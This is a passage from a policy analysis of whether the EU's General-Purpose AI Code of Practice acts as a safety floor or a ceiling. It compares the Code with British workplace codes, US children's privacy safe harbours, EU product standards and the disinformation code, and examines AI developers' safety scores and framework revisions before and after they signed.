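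Both hypotheses can be true at once, which makes them hard to test. Suppose four hypothetical companies score between 20 and 90 on some measure of safety, and a new code sets out practices that would score 60.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the code | 20 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 55 |
| The code acts only as a floor | 60 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
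| The code acts as a floor and a ceiling | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The average rises in both cases, but in the second the two best companies get worse. Researchers would therefore need to follow both the strongest and the weakest companies from before the code until well after it, and compare them with similar companies that had no code. They would also need to measure harm, or how well safeguards work, because a company can improve its documents without changing what it does.

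The EU Code has no performance indicators, which makes this harder. Its drafters had abandoned them by March 2025, when the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* said not to expect any in the final version.

### British health and safety codes

Under section 17 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, departing from an approved code is not in itself an offence. But if prosecutors show that an employer did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must find that it broke the underlying duty unless the employer proves that it complied in some other way. The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator, tells employers that if they follow the code, they will be doing enough to comply with the law on the specific matters it covers.

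Workplaces have become much safer under this system. In Great Britain, 651 employees died in accidents at work in 1974, compared with fewer than 150 workers a year in the early 2020s. The codes don't explain all of the improvement, since many people moved out of mining and heavy industry over the same period, and the 1974 Act also introduced new general duties and a new inspectorate. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that codes inevitably keep safety standards low.

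The limit to "specific matters" may be the most useful part of the design. An employer that discovers a danger its code does not mention must still deal with it, as far as is reasonably practicable. Unlike the photo-sharing app with disappearing posts, it would have no protection if it ignored the danger.

### Children's privacy in the United States

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 created a safe harbour in which industry groups write guidelines and ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to approve them. Companies that follow approved guidelines count as complying with the FTC's children's privacy rule. Each group has to check its members, at least once a year under the current rule, but those members also pay the group.

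Some groups checked their members poorly. In 2014 TRUSTe, which ran one of the approved programmes, settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised for companies displaying its privacy seals. In 2021 another group, Aristotle International, decided to withdraw after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly, and the FTC removed it from its list.

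For their 2018 paper *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 popular free children's Android apps through automated tests that recorded what data each app sent and to whom. Most of the apps potentially violated the privacy rule, and potential violations were also common among apps certified by an approved programme. Automated tests cannot prove a legal breach, but the results show that certification did not guarantee the minimum standard it was supposed to.

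Certification can even attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's ordinary privacy seal, which was not specific to children, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out.

A code therefore sets a minimum standard only if someone checks compliance honestly and often. The AI Office has no financial reason to be lenient with signatories, since they do not pay it for certification, but its safety staff is small.

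### European product standards

The EU can end the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission can then restrict the standard's official reference, or end the presumption by withdrawing the reference.

In 2015 the European Commission restricted a standard for earth-moving machinery because its clause on how much the driver could see was not good enough. Manufacturers that followed the standard were no longer presumed to comply with the law on that point, but they kept the presumption for the rest of the standard. This kind of restriction lets regulators remove protection from one weak clause without leaving companies unsure about everything else. The AI Act has no similar procedure for challenging a single measure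 in the EU Code, though the Commission can reassess the Code's adequacy.

The EU's Court of Justice has also made standards more like law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so it could interpret them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that the standards bodies had sold, because people need to be able to read documents that affect their rights. The Court did not rule in either case on whether standards make products safer, and there is little direct evidence on that question. The EU Code is free to read, which makes it easier for outsiders to notice what it leaves out.

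### The EU's disinformation code

Large online platforms agreed a voluntary code on disinformation in 2018 and a stronger one in 2022. Each platform chose which commitments to accept. Twitter (now X) left in May 2023.

That September, the technology company TrustLab published a comparison of six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, which found that disinformation was easiest to discover on X. The floor hypothesis predicts this for a company that leaves a code. But X had changed owners in October 2022 and dismissed many of the staff who dealt with harmful content, so its new management probably explains both the withdrawal and the disinformation.

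In February 2025 the Commission recognised the code under the Digital Services Act, effective from July. Very large platforms can now cite their adherence as one way of reducing the risks the Act requires them to address, and independent auditors check whether they keep their commitments. But Democracy Reporting International, a research and campaign group, found that the largest platforms accepted nearly a third fewer commitments in early 2025 than in 2022. Several had dropped their commitments on fact-checking.

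Companies may have been willing to promise more when breaking a promise had no consequences. Political opposition to fact-checking had also grown in the United States, so legal recognition is not the only plausible cause of the cuts. The remaining commitments are easier to enforce, but it is unclear whether users are better off with fewer audited commitments than with more unaudited ones.

### How AI developers compared when they signed

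No published study appears to have scored the Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office in confidence, or graded companies' frameworks against every measure in the final EU Code. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has compared companies' practices with individual Code measures, for example in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). It gives these comparisons to the experts who grade companies for its safety index, but they grade by their own judgement.

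Many developers already did something similar to what the Code would require. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code* searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure in the third draft. For most measures, at least five companies had a relevant passage. Such a passage may commit a company to much less than the measure requires, so this shows only that the drafters had largely started from ideas the industry already accepted.

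*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed how strong those promises were. It scored the public frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best developer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

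These criteria are stricter than the Code in places, so a company can score low without breaking its commitments. But some of the gaps concern things the Code requires. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, and all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. No company had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators report without interference. If the Code works as a minimum standard, these scores should be among the first to rise.

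Signatories started only slightly ahead of non-signatories on governance, which includes who makes risk decisions and who can challenge them. Stelling and colleagues' scores average 24% for the seven companies that signed the Code's safety chapter and 21% for the five that did not. G42, a non-signatory from the United Arab Emirates, scored 38%, more than every signatory except Anthropic.

The gap was wider on transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, and signatories averaged 11.2 points more than non-signatories. One of the index's leaders had helped write the Code, but the team did not attribute the gap to the Code, since it had appeared midway through their research. It seems more likely that companies that were already open were more willing to sign. Scores also varied widely among the companies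 counted as signatories, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI 14.

### What changed after they signed

The Future of Life Institute has graded eight of the same companies twice since the Code appeared. A panel of independent experts scores each company from 0 to 4.3, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. In its December *AI Safety Index* (2025), the institute judged that companies' practices still fell below the Code's standard. Most of the companies scored lower in the next edition, the July *AI Safety Index* (2026).

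| Company | Signed the safety chapter? | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Meta | No | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | No | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek | No | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

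The four signatories' scores fell by an average of 0.16 points and the four non-signatories' by 0.17, so signing made no visible difference over these seven months. The fall may partly reflect changes in the index, which gained a new panel member and two new indicators, on military uses and on major safety incidents. Neither edition measures companies from before the Code, and both predate the Commission's power to fine them. The AI Act also applies to non-signatories, so it could have raised standards in both groups, and a comparison between them would not show this.

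Mistral joined the index in July and came last with 0.33. The panel recommended that it publish a full safety framework. Mistral might have given the AI Office one that outsiders cannot see, so its score is better evidence of poor transparency than of a broken commitment. But the score shows that a company can sign the full code early and still look very weak to independent experts.

The frameworks have become broader and looser. In September 2025, weeks after Google signed the Code, its AI laboratory Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework that added harmful manipulation, one of the four risks every signatory must examine. The transparency index presents this as evidence that the Code affected what companies disclose. Stelling and colleagues found that the same version removed numerical benchmarks from some danger thresholds, no longer named the councils that oversee Google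 DeepMind's decisions, and added a marginal-risk clause like those the Signatory Taskforce later discussed.

xAI published a revised framework on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after it signed the safety chapter. Its February version had committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards. The August version contained no such commitment, and often replaced "would" with "may". On this point, xAI's public promise had become weaker than the commitment it had just made to the EU. One possible reason is legal caution. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks under a law that its governor signed that September, and firm promises are riskier when a government can enforce them.

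*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces this process over a longer period, covering 710 commitments across 12 revisions of developers' frameworks. When companies substantively changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it 75% of the time. Zhu did not separate signatories from non-signatories, but the revision dates allow a rough comparison.

| Revisions | Number | Existing commitments changed | Share weakened, removed or relocated |
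|---|---|---|---|
| By future signatories, before they signed | 3 | 90 | 87% |
| By signatories, after they signed | 7 | 178 | 73% |
| By the non-signatories Meta and Naver | 2 | 39 | 56% |

After signing, signatories still loosened more commitments than they tightened, though the share they loosened was lower than before. With so few revisions, that drop may mean nothing. A single rewrite by Anthropic accounts for 56 of the 130 commitments loosened after signing. Companies also added new commitments, which the table leaves out. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, added 57 in one revision, more than any other company.

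Zhu's figures may exaggerate the loss because they group commitments that were moved elsewhere with those that were weakened. Anthropic, for example, moved its security audit commitments into a separate compliance document. Language models also did much of the classification. Zhu settled disagreements, but no second person checked the results independently. When two other models reclassified a sample, they still labelled more than three quarters of the changes as weakening.

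In these results, the legal requirements look more like a ceiling than a floor, because companies that had promised more are withdrawing some of those promises. But the main cause may be competition. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally, and some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Meta did not sign the Code, which suggests that signing it did not cause the retreat.

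The AI Office could watch for this erosion more closely than outsiders can, because signatories must send it each new version of their framework with a changelog explaining how and why it changed. Zhu objects that a company can meet this requirement by describing broad themes. In eight revisions that companies explained publicly, the explanations did not make clear exactly what had happened to 64% of the changed or added commitments. They left 70% of weakened commitments unclear, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. Even without such a rule, the AI Office can compare the old and new versions itself.

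### Keeping up with new models

A code describes good practice at the time of writing, but developers release new AI models every few months, so even the EU Code's two-year review cycle spans several generations of models. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) calls this the "pacing" problem, legal scholars' term for the lag between new technology and the rules that govern it. It affects slower industries too. In 2011 Ragnar Löfstedt, reviewing health and safety law for the British government, recommended that the regulator go through all its approved codes.

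AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, show how much a model's risks can change after release. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act assumes these risks stay fairly stable once a model is on the market. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The loss was small, but a developer that had tested the agent only in Anthropic's offices would have had a false impression of how it behaved at the newspaper.

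A code can respond by relying less on specific measures and more on outcome-based ones. The EU Code and Ofcom's codes already contain both:

| Aim | Specific measure | Outcome-based measure |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what a model can do | Give evaluators at least 20 business days | Bring out the model's full abilities |
| Protect a model from theft | Use multi-factor authentication | Withstand a skilled group with €1 million to spend |
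| Limit illegal content in search | Remove web addresses on a list of known abuse sites | Ensure that known illegal content is removed or ranked lower |

Specific measures give companies more certainty, but they become outdated. A fixed period of twenty days might be generous for a chatbot and far too short for an agent that works on its own for a week at a time. A company that kept to twenty days would still satisfy the measure, and under a rule of deemed compliance the regulator could not ask for more until it changed the code.

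An outcome-based measure does not need rewriting whenever the technology changes. Siméon Campos, who founded the research group SaferAI, made this case for the EU Code in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, saying its focus on outcomes leaves room for innovation. However, a company learns whether it has done enough only when an official judges the result. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that giving developers so much discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents.

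Putting a number on the outcome restores only some certainty. Suppose a code says that a model may answer at most 1% of dangerous requests, and officials check this with 200 test prompts, allowing two failures. A model that answers only 0.5% of such requests is twice as safe as the code demands, but it would still fail the test about 8% of the time by chance. With 2,000 prompts and 20 allowed failures, the chance falls below one in 500. Larger tests can therefore give a company more certainty, provided that the prompts resemble what real users will ask, which becomes less likely as people find new uses for the model.

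*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* suggests ways to combine the two approaches. A standard could specify how companies test their models and report the results, including how much those results vary between runs, and leave the pass mark to rules for each industry. It could also define in advance which changes to a model require a new assessment. Where nobody knows the right threshold, it could require a company to release the model in stages and watch for early signs of harm. Each of these requirements is specific enough for an official to check, and none depends on a particular generation of models.

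Hadfield and Clark would go further and change who writes the detailed rules. Governments would set the outcomes, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper methods of supervision. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. A private regulator could update its methods much faster than Parliament can approve a new Ofcom code, but it would also depend on fees from the companies it supervised, as TRUSTe did. Governments would audit the regulators, and would need enough expertise of their own to notice when a popular one had become too lenient.
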